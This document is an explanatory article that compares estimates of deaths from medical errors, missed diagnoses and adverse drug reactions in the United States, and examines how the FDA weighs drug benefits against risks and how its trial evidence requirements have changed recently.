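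Like the New York reviewers, doctors who review deaths can miss errors that were never recorded. James cites a survey in which nearly two-thirds of cardiologists admitted they had recently failed to report a serious error they knew about first-hand. Hindsight bias can instead make reviewers overcount errors, because they already know the patient died.

A less obvious problem is that all eight studies counted a death as preventable only if reviewers put the chance above 50 percent. If 100 patients died who each had a 20 percent chance of surviving with better care, better care would have saved about 20 of them, but a death review would count none. A British plan to rank hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year prompted *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* (Abel and Lyratzopoulos, 2015), which raises the related difficulty of telling whether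 any one death was avoidable.

These gaps could make 22,165 too low, perhaps by a lot. But for Makary and Daniel to be right, death reviews would have to miss about nine out of every ten preventable deaths. Deaths after discharge can't explain the difference, because Makary and Daniel count only deaths in hospital. The estimates probably differ mainly because the researchers asked different questions. Reviewers using a trigger tool ask whether an adverse event contributed to a death, and in a frail patient the answer will often be yes. Reviewers who start from a death ask whether better care would probably have prevented it. The second question is better for estimating how many hospital patients errors kill, and the answer is more likely to be in the tens of thousands than in the hundreds of thousands.

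### Reading death certificates

*Association of Adverse Effects of Medical Treatment With Mortality* (Sunshine, Meo and colleagues, 2019) used death certificates from the whole country rather than extrapolating from a few hospitals. It estimated that adverse effects of treatment were the underlying cause of 5,180 deaths in 2016. Each death can have only one underlying cause, which is the disease or injury that began the chain of events leading to death.

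This rule leaves out many deaths caused by treatment. If a patient dies from a prescribed opioid, the death usually counts as opioid abuse or accidental poisoning. A death from an infection caught in hospital usually counts under the type of infection. The doctor who completes the death certificate also may not know that treatment caused the death, or may prefer not to write it down.

Sunshine and colleagues therefore also counted the death certificates that mentioned an adverse effect of treatment anywhere in the chain of causes. These made up 2.8 percent of all death certificates from 1980 to 2014. With about 2.6 million deaths a year in the United States, that would be roughly 73,000 a year. But a mention doesn't mean that treatment was decisive, or that anyone made a mistake. Where treatment was the underlying cause, most of the deaths followed surgery, and only 8.5 percent fell into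 the category most likely to involve an error, such as an accidental cut or a wrong dose.

*Global burden and trends of adverse effects of medical treatment, 1990–2021* (Zhang, Gao and Lu, 2025) uses a later round of the same international project and estimates 122,330 deaths worldwide in 2021. That is less than half of Makary and Daniel's estimate for American hospitals alone. The gap is too large for any plausible difference in safety to explain, so it mostly reflects differences in what researchers count.

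### Deaths from missed diagnoses

The largest recent estimate covers only diagnostic errors, but in every setting from family doctors' offices to intensive care. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimated that missed or delayed diagnoses are linked to 371,000 deaths and 424,000 permanent disabilities a year.

Newman-Toker and colleagues built the estimate up from individual diseases. For example, about 952,000 Americans have a stroke each year. Earlier studies suggest that doctors initially miss 17.5 percent of strokes, or 166,000, and that 9.8 percent of all stroke patients, or about 94,000 people, are both misdiagnosed and seriously harmed. The researchers repeated this for 14 other vascular diseases, infections and cancers and added an allowance for the less common diseases in those three groups, for a total of 603,000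 serious harms. Since the three groups account for 75.8 percent of serious harms from misdiagnosis in clinical studies, they divided by 0.758 to get 795,000. They then assumed that 46.7 percent of the harms were deaths.

Every step of the estimate adds uncertainty. The general rate at which diagnostic errors cause serious harm comes from five studies with a total of 374 serious harms, and the researchers used malpractice claims to adjust that rate for each disease. When they counted only the main diagnosis for each hospital stay, to reduce the risk of counting patients twice, estimated deaths fell to about 256,000.

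Some of the error rates, including the one for stroke, come from the same team's review of emergency departments. When that review appeared in 2022, ten emergency medicine organizations questioned its sources, interpretation of the data and conclusions, according to *Online public response to emergency department diagnostic error report*. Those organizations represent the doctors the review criticized, so their opposition is not surprising, but it means that important inputs to the estimate are in dispute.

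A more basic problem is that the method doesn't establish that the delay caused the death. It counts patients whom doctors failed to diagnose promptly and who then suffered serious harm from the disease. Some would have died even with an immediate diagnosis. Newman-Toker and colleagues say it is uncertain how many of the deaths were preventable and how much life the patients lost. They do have evidence that prompt diagnosis matters for several of the diseases. A correct initial diagnosis of ischemic stroke, for instance, is associated with roughly a fivefold reduction in death or disability.

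Most of the 371,000 deaths result from care outside hospital wards, which trigger tools and death reviews usually don't cover, so this estimate doesn't directly contradict the lower ones. But Newman-Toker and colleagues attribute about 105,000 of the deaths to diagnostic errors in inpatient care, nearly five times Rodwin and colleagues' total for all types of error. Reviewers of hospital deaths do look for missed diagnoses, and diagnostic errors are among the most common causes of the preventable deaths they find. The gap probably exists partly because reviewers overlook most of the fatal diagnostic errors and partly because many of the 105,000 patients would have died anyway, but no study has yet shown how much each contributes.

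### The estimates compared

| Deaths a year in the United States | Method | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,180 (Sunshine and colleagues) | Death certificates, 2016 | Deaths with treatment as the underlying cause, with or without error | Certificates often omit medical harm or record it under another cause |
| 22,165, or up to 7,150 among patients expected to live more than three months (Rodwin and colleagues) | Doctors' reviews of 12,503 hospital deaths | Hospital deaths that better care would probably have prevented | No American studies in the pool; misses deaths after discharge and unrecorded errors |
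| 44,000 to 98,000 (Institute of Medicine) | Reviews of admissions in three states, scaled up | Deaths involving a preventable adverse event | Does not show how many patients would have survived |
| 251,454 (Makary and Daniel) | Average of earlier studies, scaled up | Hospital deaths attributed to error | Inconsistent treatment of preventability; implies that errors cause a third of hospital deaths |
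| 210,000 to 440,000 (James) | Four trigger-tool studies, scaled up and then doubled | Deaths to which preventable harm in hospital contributed | Based on 38 deaths; the doubling relies on interviews with survivors |
| 371,000 (Newman-Toker and colleagues) | Disease incidence multiplied by rates of error and harm | Deaths linked to missed or delayed diagnosis in all settings | Does not show that prompt diagnosis would have prevented the deaths |

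## How many people are killed by medicines, including those used correctly?

Medicines kill some patients through errors, which hospitals try to eliminate, and others through adverse reactions to correctly used drugs, which hospitals expect because no one knows how to use the drugs without causing them. American estimates range from several thousand deaths a year from errors to 106,000 from adverse reactions. Based on the more recent evidence, a reasonable guess is that drugs contribute to about 40,000 deaths a year in American hospitals, and that better care could have prevented up to half of them.

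### Deaths from medication errors

In a widely cited study of American death certificates, David Phillips, a sociologist at the University of California San Diego, and his colleagues counted 7,391 deaths from medication errors in 1993, up from 2,876 in 1983. According to the Institute of Medicine, these were accidental poisonings by drugs or biological products after errors that patients or medical staff had acknowledged.

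The count leaves out deaths from errors that nobody noticed or admitted to. That probably excludes a lot of deaths, because staff report few drug injuries of any kind. In one study the Institute cites, they filed an incident report or called the pharmacy hotline for only three of 54 patients who had an adverse drug event. In another, doctors, nurses and pharmacists reported 92 of 731 adverse drug events, and automated signals in the hospital's computer revealed nearly all the rest. Staff may well be better at reporting deaths than milder injuries, but the certificates still give an implausibly low figure for hospitals. They attribute one in 854 inpatient deaths to medication errors, which would be only about 840 of the roughly 715,000 deaths in American hospitals each year.

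The count also includes deaths from patients' own errors, even when no doctor or nurse made a mistake. In a later study by Phillips, reported by Pharmacy Times, deaths from medication errors "in a health care or other setting" rose by 5 percent, while deaths in a category involving street drugs rose by 555 percent. Phillips blamed a shift of care out of hospitals, which left patients to manage more of their medicines without supervision. Greater carelessness in hospitals may therefore explain little of the growth in the death-certificate count.

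*Prevalence and economic burden of medication errors in the NHS in England* (2018) estimated that 66 million potentially clinically significant medication errors happen each year. Its researchers found little evidence on how often errors lead to harm, so they used studies of adverse drug reactions to estimate that "definitely avoidable" reactions cause 712 deaths a year and contribute to 1,708. Scaled up to the American population, those figures would be about 4,200 and 10,000. Phillips's 7,391 falls between them, but this is only weak support for his figure or the English ones, because they measure different things.

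### Scaling up from 78 deaths

The best-known estimate for drugs used correctly is much higher. It comes from *Incidence of Adverse Drug Reactions in Hospitalized Patients* (1998), in which Lazarou, Pomeranz and Corey combined 39 prospective studies, where American hospital patients were monitored for drug reactions. The three researchers tried to exclude medication errors, overdoses, drug abuse, patients who had not followed instructions, and reactions only possibly due to a drug. "These are not mistakes," Pomeranz told ABC, as quoted in California Healthline's *Adverse Drug Reactions*.

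The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination's *Incidence of adverse drug reactions in hospitalized patients*, a critical summary of the paper, gives the two rates behind the estimate:

- In ten studies with 28,872 patients, 0.19 percent of patients had a fatal reaction to a drug they received in hospital. Across about 33 million admissions in 1994, that is 63,000 deaths.
- In six studies with 17,753 patients, 0.13 percent of patients entered hospital because of a drug reaction and died of it. That adds 43,000 deaths.

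The combined estimate is 106,000 deaths, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 76,000 to 137,000. Lazarou and his colleagues concluded that adverse drug reactions ranked between fourth and sixth among the leading causes of death in the United States.

The most damaging criticism came from the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress. Its *Adverse Drug Events* (2000) points out that the 16 studies of fatal reactions recorded only 78 deaths, and that more than 40 percent of those came from a single study published in 1973. Only four of the studies appeared after 1976, and they recorded five deaths in total. The estimate for 1994 therefore mostly describes patients treated at least 20 years earlier, when doctors used different drugs and generally used them less intensively. Five deaths are too few to show how the rate had changed since then, because by chance alone the true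 number could be anywhere from a third of that to more than double it.

Lazarou and his colleagues replied that they had since analyzed unpublished data from 32 more studies in other industrialized countries and found no rise or fall in fatal reactions over time. This makes the age of the data somewhat less of a concern, but only if American hospitals followed the same pattern. The researchers accepted that the recent American studies were too small to give a reliable estimate alone.

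Other critics thought the hospitals were unrepresentative. David Bates, a safety researcher in Boston, argued in an editorial published with the paper that such studies are usually done in academic hospitals, whose patients are sicker and have more reactions. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Study raises alarming concerns* quotes the editorial. Bates was right about the bias, but it may not change the result much. Patients in the studies stayed 10.6 days on average, compared with 7.6 days nationally, and Lazarou and colleagues calculated that a normal stay would have reduced the rate of in-hospital reactions of all severities from 10.9 to 8.7 percent. They also calculated that if the studies had included no maternity patients, and maternity patients never had reactions, the estimate would fall to 93,000 deaths. If fatal reactions fall in proportion to milder ones, both corrections together give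 about 82,000 deaths, which is still within the original confidence interval.

The large differences among the studies are harder to correct for. Researchers had used different methods to decide what counted as a reaction. Lazarou and colleagues also acknowledged that some studies had not separated out errors in giving the drugs, which weakens the claim that all 106,000 deaths happened without mistakes. Differences in the number of drugs taken and the length of stay explained only 43 percent of the variation in the rate of in-hospital reactions. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination nevertheless judged that the Lazarou team's cautious conclusions appeared valid. Kvasz, Allen and colleagues, in *Adverse Drug Reactions in Hospitalized Patients*, reexamined the source studies and the pooling methods and judged the conclusions invalid.

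A later estimate used a comparison group, which would help answer the objection that many of these patients would have died anyway. Bond and Raehl (2006), quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Adverse Drug Reaction Deaths in US Hospitals*, found that a drug reaction in hospital raised a patient's risk of death by about 20 percent. They calculated that reactions directly cause 8,336 deaths a year in American hospitals, about an eighth of Lazarou's 63,000 for reactions that began there. The true number is probably higher, because the comparison can include only reactions that somebody recognized and recorded. But the large gap suggests that in many of the deaths Lazarou and colleagues counted, the patient's illness contributed at least as much as the drug.

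### What share of hospital deaths involve drugs?

*Drug-related deaths among inpatients* (Patel, Patel and Bhalla, 2022) pooled 23 studies from the United States and other countries. It estimated that 5.6 percent of hospital deaths were related to drugs and that almost half of these were preventable. If those rates applied to 715,000 American hospital deaths a year, about 40,000 would be drug-related, and a little under 20,000 of those would be preventable.

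A European review implies a similar total. *Epidemiology of drug-related deaths in European hospitals* (2021) pooled six studies. According to a summary by SPS, a pharmacy service in England's NHS, drug-related deaths made up 7.3 percent of hospital deaths and occurred in 0.13 percent of hospitalized patients. At 33 million admissions, 0.13 percent would be about 43,000 deaths.

The preventable share is hard to reconcile with Rodwin and colleagues' estimate that only 3.1 percent of hospital deaths are preventable, whatever the cause. Almost half of 5.6 percent is about 2.7 percent, which would leave 0.4 percent of hospital deaths for missed diagnoses, surgical mistakes, infections and all other preventable causes.

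Part of the explanation is probably that drug researchers use "preventable" in a weaker sense. Rodwin and colleagues counted a death only if reviewers thought better care would probably have prevented it. In the European studies, most deaths came from bleeding or from infections in patients whose drugs had suppressed their immune systems. SPS describes both as predictable effects of the dose and therefore "potentially avoidable". But a doctor can predict that some chemotherapy patients will get serious infections and still not know how to prevent them all without withholding the chemotherapy. If the studies that Patel and colleagues pooled used a similarly loose standard, their "almost half" would include many deaths that Rodwin's reviewers would have rated as unpreventable.

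The two groups of studies also differ in which deaths they attribute to care. In Europe, reactions that began in hospital accounted for 2.7 percent of hospital deaths, so most of the drug-related deaths began with a reaction at home. Most of Rodwin's studies counted errors made before admission, but a patient who bleeds at home while taking a correctly prescribed blood thinner may not be counted as a victim of error. Both estimates also pool studies from several countries with different patients, so some of the mismatch may come from those differences rather than from definitions.

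The American Society of Pharmacovigilance, which campaigns on drug safety, has a much larger estimate that has circulated since March 2025. It estimates that adverse drug events kill about 250,000 Americans a year and are the third leading cause of death. According to Practical Neurology's *New Analysis Suggests Adverse Drug Events Are the 3rd Leading Cause* (2025), the total combines reactions and prescribing errors with prescription drug overdoses and misuse. Deaths from overdose and misuse are weak evidence of how dangerous a medicine is for a patient who takes it as prescribed.

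The hospital studies cannot count people who die of a drug reaction at home, and they can miss a reaction that looks like the disease. For example, doctors used to give drugs for irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack. A large trial then showed that the drugs doubled the risk of cardiac arrest and death. Doctors had not noticed the harm because heart patients often die of heart problems. GAO cites an estimate that these drugs caused up to 50,000 premature deaths. A reviewer reading one patient's record at a time could have recognized few of these deaths as drug reactions.

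### Emergency visits and hospital admissions

Researchers have better data on injuries that send people to hospital. *US Emergency Department Visits Attributed to Medication Harms, 2017-2019* (2021) used 96,925 cases from a nationally representative sample of 60 emergency departments. It estimated 6.1 visits a year for every 1,000 people, or about 2 million nationwide, and 38.6 percent of them led to a hospital stay. About 69 percent of the visits followed therapeutic use of a medicine, and the rest followed other uses, including young children getting hold of pills. Therapeutic use therefore accounted for about 4.2 visits per 1,000 people. This is close to the 4 per 1,000 that Medical Xpress' *Study examines rates, causes of emergency department visits for adverse drug events* (2016) reports for adverse drug events in 2013 and 2014. The CDC, the US public health agency, now reports more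 than 1.5 million emergency visits a year for adverse drug events.

Older people are at greatest risk, with 12.1 visits per 1,000 people aged 65 or over, compared with 5.0 among younger people. In 2026, *Attitudes Toward Deprescribing Among Older Adults Seeking Care in the Emergency Department* put the annual number of visits by older Americans at 450,000 to 550,000 and cited an estimate that 70 percent were preventable. One remedy is deprescribing, or stopping medicines that may do harm or no longer help, but emergency staff rarely do it. They worry about overruling the doctor who prescribed the drug and often struggle to review a complete list of what the patient takes.

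Australia has an estimated 250,000 medication-related hospital admissions a year, according to *Clinical outcomes of adverse drug reaction-related hospital admissions in older adults* (January 2026). In a population of about 27 million, that is about nine per 1,000 people, nearly four times the American rate of hospital stays after emergency visits for medication harm. At least part of the difference probably comes from what is counted, since the American figure includes only acute harms that emergency doctors diagnosed, while "medication-related" can cover a wider range of problems.

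Estimates also depend on how carefully researchers look for drug reactions. In 2025, *Checklist-Based Identification of Adverse Drug Reactions in Emergency Department Patients* reported on 34,747 records from an emergency department. The doctors on duty had recorded a drug reaction as the reason for 2.4 percent of visits. Researchers reviewed the same records with a checklist and found that a reaction might have been responsible for 6.0 percent. The checklist flagged possible reactions, so some of the additional cases may not have been real ones, but emergency doctors probably miss many.

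### The drugs that do most of the damage

A few types of drug cause much of this harm. In the American data for 2013 and 2014, the leading groups were anticoagulants (which reduce blood clotting), antibiotics, diabetes drugs and opioid painkillers. From 2017 to 2019, therapeutic use of anticoagulants led to 4.5 emergency visits a year per 1,000 people aged 65 or over, more than a third of that age group's visits for medication harm. Diabetes drugs led to another 1.8. In the European review, bleeding from drugs that prevent clots caused 39 percent of drug-related deaths, and infections in patients whose drugs had suppressed their immune systems caused 27.5 percent.

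Wide use alone doesn't explain the harm from these drugs, since GAO found that statins, which lower cholesterol, and antihistamines were also heavily used but rarely associated with serious reactions. Many of the more harmful drugs injure patients through the same effect that makes them work. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and too much can lower it to the point of coma. Opioids relieve pain but also slow breathing. For warfarin, an old and common anticoagulant, the effective dose is close to the toxic one, and the drug's label lists significant interactions with about a hundred others. This also makes it harder to tell a reaction from an error. If a patient on warfarin bleeds, one reviewer may see an unavoidable risk and another may think the doctor should have tested the patient's blood sooner.

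Doctors keep prescribing these drugs because the untreated disease is usually worse. People with type 1 diabetes die without insulin. The trade-off for warfarin is easier to put into numbers. In atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clots can form in the heart and travel to the brain, where they cause strokes. The Atrial Fibrillation Investigators pooled five early trials of warfarin in 1994. Their annual rates work out as follows:

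| Per 1,000 patients a year | Without warfarin | With warfarin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes | 45 | 14 | 31 fewer |
| Major bleeds | 10 | 13 | 3 more |

On these figures, warfarin prevents about ten strokes for every major bleed it causes. Ordinary patients probably do less well, because they tend to be older and sicker than the people in trials. But even if warfarin caused five times as many major bleeds in ordinary practice, it would still prevent about two strokes for each one. Among patients with a much lower risk of stroke, say 5 in 1,000 a year, the same proportional benefit would prevent only three or four strokes per 1,000 patients a year, about as many as the major bleeds it caused. Whether warfarin is a good choice therefore depends on the patient's risk of stroke.

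The example also shows how a count of drug injuries can mislead. A researcher who followed the 1,000 patients on warfarin would find 13 major bleeds and might blame the drug for all of them, although about ten would have happened without it. The count would also leave out the 31 patients who avoided a stroke.

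## How much harm does a regulator accept when it approves a drug?

American law requires the FDA to find a drug safe and effective but sets no maximum number of deaths that the drug may cause. The agency takes "safe" to mean only that the benefits outweigh the risks, so warfarin can stay on the market although it makes some patients bleed.

### Weighing benefit against risk

In 2012 Congress told the FDA to adopt a structured framework for these judgments, but specified that it would not change the criteria for approval. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a guidance document for drug companies, describes the approach as "structured, qualitative". Reviewers consider how serious the disease is, how well existing treatments work, what the new drug's benefits are, and what its risks are and how doctors could reduce them. For each, they record the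 evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons, before writing an overall conclusion. They use no formula to convert deaths and recoveries into a common unit.

The FDA accepts more risk when patients have no good alternative, and less when safer treatments exist or when healthy people would take the drug to prevent a disease. It treats uncertainty similarly, and may accept smaller trials for a serious rare disease than for a common, mild one. If a drug's risks seem to outweigh its benefits, the agency can sometimes change that balance by approving a lower dose, requiring monitoring, or limiting the drug to the patients who benefit most.

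The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and harms across the whole group of patients it is intended for. Some patients might gladly take a risky drug, but the FDA would reject it if it did more harm than good overall and doctors couldn't identify the people it would help. Reviewers may also consider harm to people who were never meant to take the drug. For opioid painkillers, this includes misuse and overdose among anyone who might get hold of the pills.

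A judgment without a number is hard for outsiders to check. The FDA also assesses each drug separately, so it never decides how much harm all drugs together may do. But setting the same limit on harm for every drug would make little sense. A risk of one death per 1,000 patients would be well worth taking to cure a cancer that kills most patients within a year, but clearly unacceptable for relieving hay fever.

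### Accepting brain hemorrhages to treat strokes

Alteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, is an example of how much harm the FDA will accept for a large benefit. Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Alteplase can reopen the artery, but it can also cause bleeding in the brain, which is often fatal. In 1995 the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke published a trial in which 624 patients received either alteplase or a placebo within three hours of their first symptoms. Its results work out as follows:

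| Per 1,000 patients | Placebo | Alteplase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no disability after three months | 260 | 390 | 130 more |
| Brain hemorrhage with symptoms within 36 hours | 6 | 64 | 58 more |
| Dead after three months | 210 | 170 | 40 fewer, possibly by chance |

The disability figures come from the second part of the trial, which had 333 patients. They already include the effects of the hemorrhages, because a patient who bled badly would be counted as disabled or dead at three months. The 130 additional good recoveries are therefore the net gain after the harm from the 58 hemorrhages.

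The FDA approved alteplase for stroke in 1996, long before it adopted its present framework, but the reasoning fits that framework. Stroke was a common cause of death and disability, and no approved drug treated the blockage itself. Doctors could also limit the risk by first scanning the brain to rule out existing bleeding and by treating only patients who arrived in time.

Critics pointed out that the patients who received alteplase had milder strokes on average to begin with. An independent committee reanalyzed the data in 2004 and found that the benefit remained after adjusting for this. Later evidence gave less support to the apparent reduction in deaths. Emberson and colleagues (2014) pooled nine trials with 6,756 patients and found that alteplase raised the rate of fatal brain hemorrhage within a week from 0.4 to 2.7 percent, or about 23 more deaths per 1,000 patients. Deaths from all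 causes within 90 days were slightly more common with alteplase (17.9 percent versus 16.5 percent), although that difference could be due to chance. Among patients treated within three hours, 33 percent made a good recovery with alteplase and 23 percent without it. The case for the drug is that it prevents disability in more patients than it kills by hemorrhage.

### How much risk would patients take?

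Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends partly on how patients feel about disability and death. Researchers can measure this as a maximum acceptable risk, the highest chance of a particular harm that a patient will accept for a particular benefit.

Asking people directly for the highest percentage risk they would accept often gives unreliable answers, so researchers often use a choice experiment. Each patient sees a series of pairs of imaginary treatments with different benefits and risks, and picks one from each pair. The researchers then estimate how much each feature affects the choices. Suppose that delaying disability by two years adds 1.2 points to a treatment's appeal, and that every 0.1 percentage point of fatal risk subtracts 0.3 points. The maximum acceptable risk for the two-year delay is then 0.4 percent, the level at which the risk cancels the benefit.

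Johnson, Van Houtven and colleagues (2009) used this method with 651 people who had multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the nerves. Natalizumab, an effective treatment for it, can allow a virus to cause a brain infection called progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), which often kills or disables. In return for a treatment that cut their relapses from four to one and delayed the worsening of their disability from three years to five, patients would on average accept these annual risks:

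- 0.38 percent for death or disability from PML
- 0.39 percent for death from liver failure
- 0.48 percent for death from leukemia.

The known risk of PML was then about 1 in 1,000 over 18 months of treatment, or roughly 0.07 percent a year. On average, the patients would have accepted more than five times that risk.

This is good evidence that many patients would accept some risk of death to delay disability, but the exact percentages are less reliable because the choices were hypothetical and people find it hard to tell small probabilities apart. An average also doesn't show that some patients would refuse the treatment however small the risk. The FDA accepts studies of patients' preferences as evidence of which benefits matter and which trade-offs are acceptable, but it does not base its decision on them alone.

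### What trials are too small to see

Patients and regulators can weigh only the risks they know about, and many trials are too small to reveal a rare one. If a drug harms a fraction *p* of its users, the chance that none of *n* patients in a trial suffers the harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if none of *n* patients suffers a harm, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. A trial of 300 patients with no cases of liver failure therefore cannot rule out that the drug causes liver failure in nearly 1 percent of users.

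The main international standard for the size of a drug's safety data comes from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which American, European and Japanese regulators agree on common requirements. ICH's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) covers drugs for the long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening. The rule of three gives the highest rate of harm that would be consistent with seeing no cases:

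| Patients who take the drug | Length of treatment | Highest rate consistent with no cases |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 in total | Any, including short-term | 1 in 500 |
| 300 to 600 | Six months | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| 100 | One year | 1 in 33 |

The regulators chose these numbers partly because most adverse drug events seemed to appear within the first few months, and partly because larger trials are impractical. They did not expect trials to characterize harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. The ICH guideline calls for more patients when a drug's benefit is small or when healthy people would take it for prevention, and allows fewer when the disease is rare.

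Companies often test drugs in about as many patients as the standard suggests. Among 200 new medicines approved in Europe between 2000 and 2010, the median number of patients studied before approval was 438 for medicines that treat rare diseases and 1,708 for the rest. If none of 438 patients suffered a particular harm, the true rate could still be about 1 in 150.

Suppose a drug kills 1 in every 10,000 users. If 3,000 patients take it in trials, the chance that it kills none of them is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74 percent. If the drug then reached the market and 10 million people took it, about 1,000 of them would die.

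A single death in the trials might not reveal the problem either. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 of these patients would die of a heart attack without the drug, and the drug raises that number to 11. Researchers would need about 1.6 million patients in each arm of a trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A harm such as sudden liver failure would be much easier to recognize, because very few people suffer it unless a drug or disease causes it.

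When the FDA approves such a drug, it cannot weigh the 1,000 deaths as it weighed the hemorrhages from alteplase. But it knows that any new drug might have a rare, fatal effect, and it describes some uncertainty of this kind as inevitable in its guidance. Approving the drug can still be reasonable. If the drug also prevents one death for every 1,000 users, it will save 10,000 of the 10 million, and delaying approval for larger trials could lead to more deaths than it prevented. If the drug only relieves a mild symptom, no comparable benefit offsets the 1,000 deaths.

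### When the limit was a number

Between 2008 and 2020, the FDA set a numerical limit on the heart risk from drugs for type 2 diabetes. It had previously approved these drugs mainly because they lowered blood sugar, without requiring trials large enough to show their effects on the heart. In 2007, Nissen and Wolski pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, and calculated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43 percent, with a confidence interval of 3 to 98 percent. Heart disease is a leading cause of death among people with diabetes, so a drug could control their blood sugar and still do them more harm than good.

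In December 2008 the FDA asked companies to compare major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, between patients on a new diabetes drug and a control group. The limit applied to the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' risks:

- If the upper end was 1.8 or more, the company needed more evidence before approval.
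- If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug, but the company had to continue testing afterward to show that the upper end was below 1.3.
- If it was already below 1.3, the company generally did not need another cardiovascular trial.

The FDA's 1.8 limit applied to the highest risk ratio that the data could not rule out, so the best estimate had to be considerably lower than an 80 percent increase in risk. Under standard assumptions, a company needs about 122 cardiovascular events in its trials to have a 90 percent chance of passing the 1.8 test with a drug that has no effect on the heart. With that many events, the drug could pass only if the observed increase in risk was below about 26 percent. The 1.3 test needs about 611 events for the same chance, and the observed increase would have to be below about 11 percent. The FDA also warned that an observed ratio of 1.5 would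 not be reassuring even if the upper end of the confidence interval was under 1.8.

Still, the possible harm could affect many people. If 20 in every 1,000 patients would have a major cardiovascular event each year without the drug, an upper limit of 1.8 on the risk ratio would not rule out 16 more, and a limit of 1.3 would not rule out 6 more. Among a million users, that is up to 16,000 additional events a year under the first limit and 6,000 under the second.

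The large trials that followed did not find that the new drugs caused more of these events. In a trial of saxagliptin with 16,492 patients, the ratio was 1.00 and the upper end of the interval was 1.12. Some of the drugs protected the heart. Among 7,020 patients with diabetes and cardiovascular disease, 3.7 percent of those on empagliflozin died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.9 percent of those on a placebo.

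But in the saxagliptin trial, 3.5 percent of patients on the drug went to hospital with heart failure, compared with 2.8 percent on a placebo. Heart failure was not part of the trial's main comparison, so saxagliptin could meet the numerical limit despite this harm.

In 2018 the FDA's outside advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep requiring cardiovascular trials. In 2020 the agency withdrew the 2008 guidance because the trials had not shown the danger it was meant to prevent. In its place the FDA proposed requiring safety data from at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug, with 1,500 patients treated for at least a year and 500 for at least two years. It also proposed that trials include enough older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease.

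The new proposal may relax the standard less than it appears to. At 20 events per 1,000 patients a year, 4,000 patient-years on the drug and the same amount in a control group would produce about 160 events. For a drug with no effect on the heart, the upper end of the confidence interval would typically be near 1.36. Many trial patients are healthier than that event rate implies, though, and fewer events would leave more uncertainty. Abandoning the limit could also leave benefits undiscovered. Companies ran the large trials to rule out harm, and without them doctors might not have learned that empagliflozin prevents deaths.

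### From two trials to one

Since 2025 the FDA has loosened its requirements for evidence that a drug works, especially for rare diseases. In September 2025 it introduced principles for judging drugs that treat very small groups of patients with a known genetic defect. In February 2026 it proposed a route for treatments tailored to ultra-rare conditions (HHS, *FDA Launches Framework for Accelerating Development of Individualized Therapies for Ultra-Rare Diseases*, 2026). Newsday reported that such therapies might have been tested in only a handful of patients. If five patients take a therapy and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as 45 percent. In October the agency announced another plan, for more flexible reviews of rare disease drugs (Jensen, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, 2026).

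The most far-reaching change is the new default of one main trial plus confirmatory evidence, which Prasad and Makary announced in February 2026. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance published in June, gives the details. A company can combine one sound trial with strong supporting evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Without such evidence, it needs a highly persuasive trial, supported by early-phase data. The FDA may also relax its usual statistical threshold for a serious disease with no good treatment, or tighten it when there was little reason to expect the drug to work.

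None of this formally lowers the safety standard. The FDA acknowledges in the draft that trials large enough to show effectiveness may be too small or too short to show safety, in which case the company may need a larger, longer or additional trial. The agency also still refers companies to the 1995 ICH numbers. But the second trial used to provide safety data routinely, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the agency may now have to justify asking for a second trial.

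The new default also partly formalizes what the FDA was already doing. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026) found that the average number of trials supporting a new drug fell from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024, when 69.4 percent of approvals relied on a single trial. They worry that relying on fewer trials weakens the evidence for safety and effectiveness. But their count does not show how many patients were in the trials, and one large trial can reveal more about safety than two small ones.

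### Do critics expect more harm?

Some critics raise the possibility of more harm, but most of their objections concern other things. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) collected early responses. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, mainly objected to how two officials had announced the policy, in a short article that did not explain whom they had consulted. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the approach reasonable but wanted more detail. An anonymous industry expert came closest to predicting harm, saying that the policy would be bad if faster development brought more "safety events", and that the government should then reverse it or add controls.

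The consumer group Public Citizen complained in *FDA Approval of New Drugs* (Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2026) that the FDA was inconsistent. In March 2026 the FDA approved leucovorin for a rare neurological condition based on published case reports and its own literature review, without a clinical trial. But it had also rejected or refused about 20 rare disease drugs in eight months.

Prasad and Makary anticipated the objection that they would let harmful products onto the market. They replied that the FDA had approved dangerous and ineffective drugs even when it expected two trials, and that a second trial is no protection if both are badly designed. They also argued that reviewers could examine one trial more closely than two. These points may be true, but they do not show that one good trial is as informative as two good ones.

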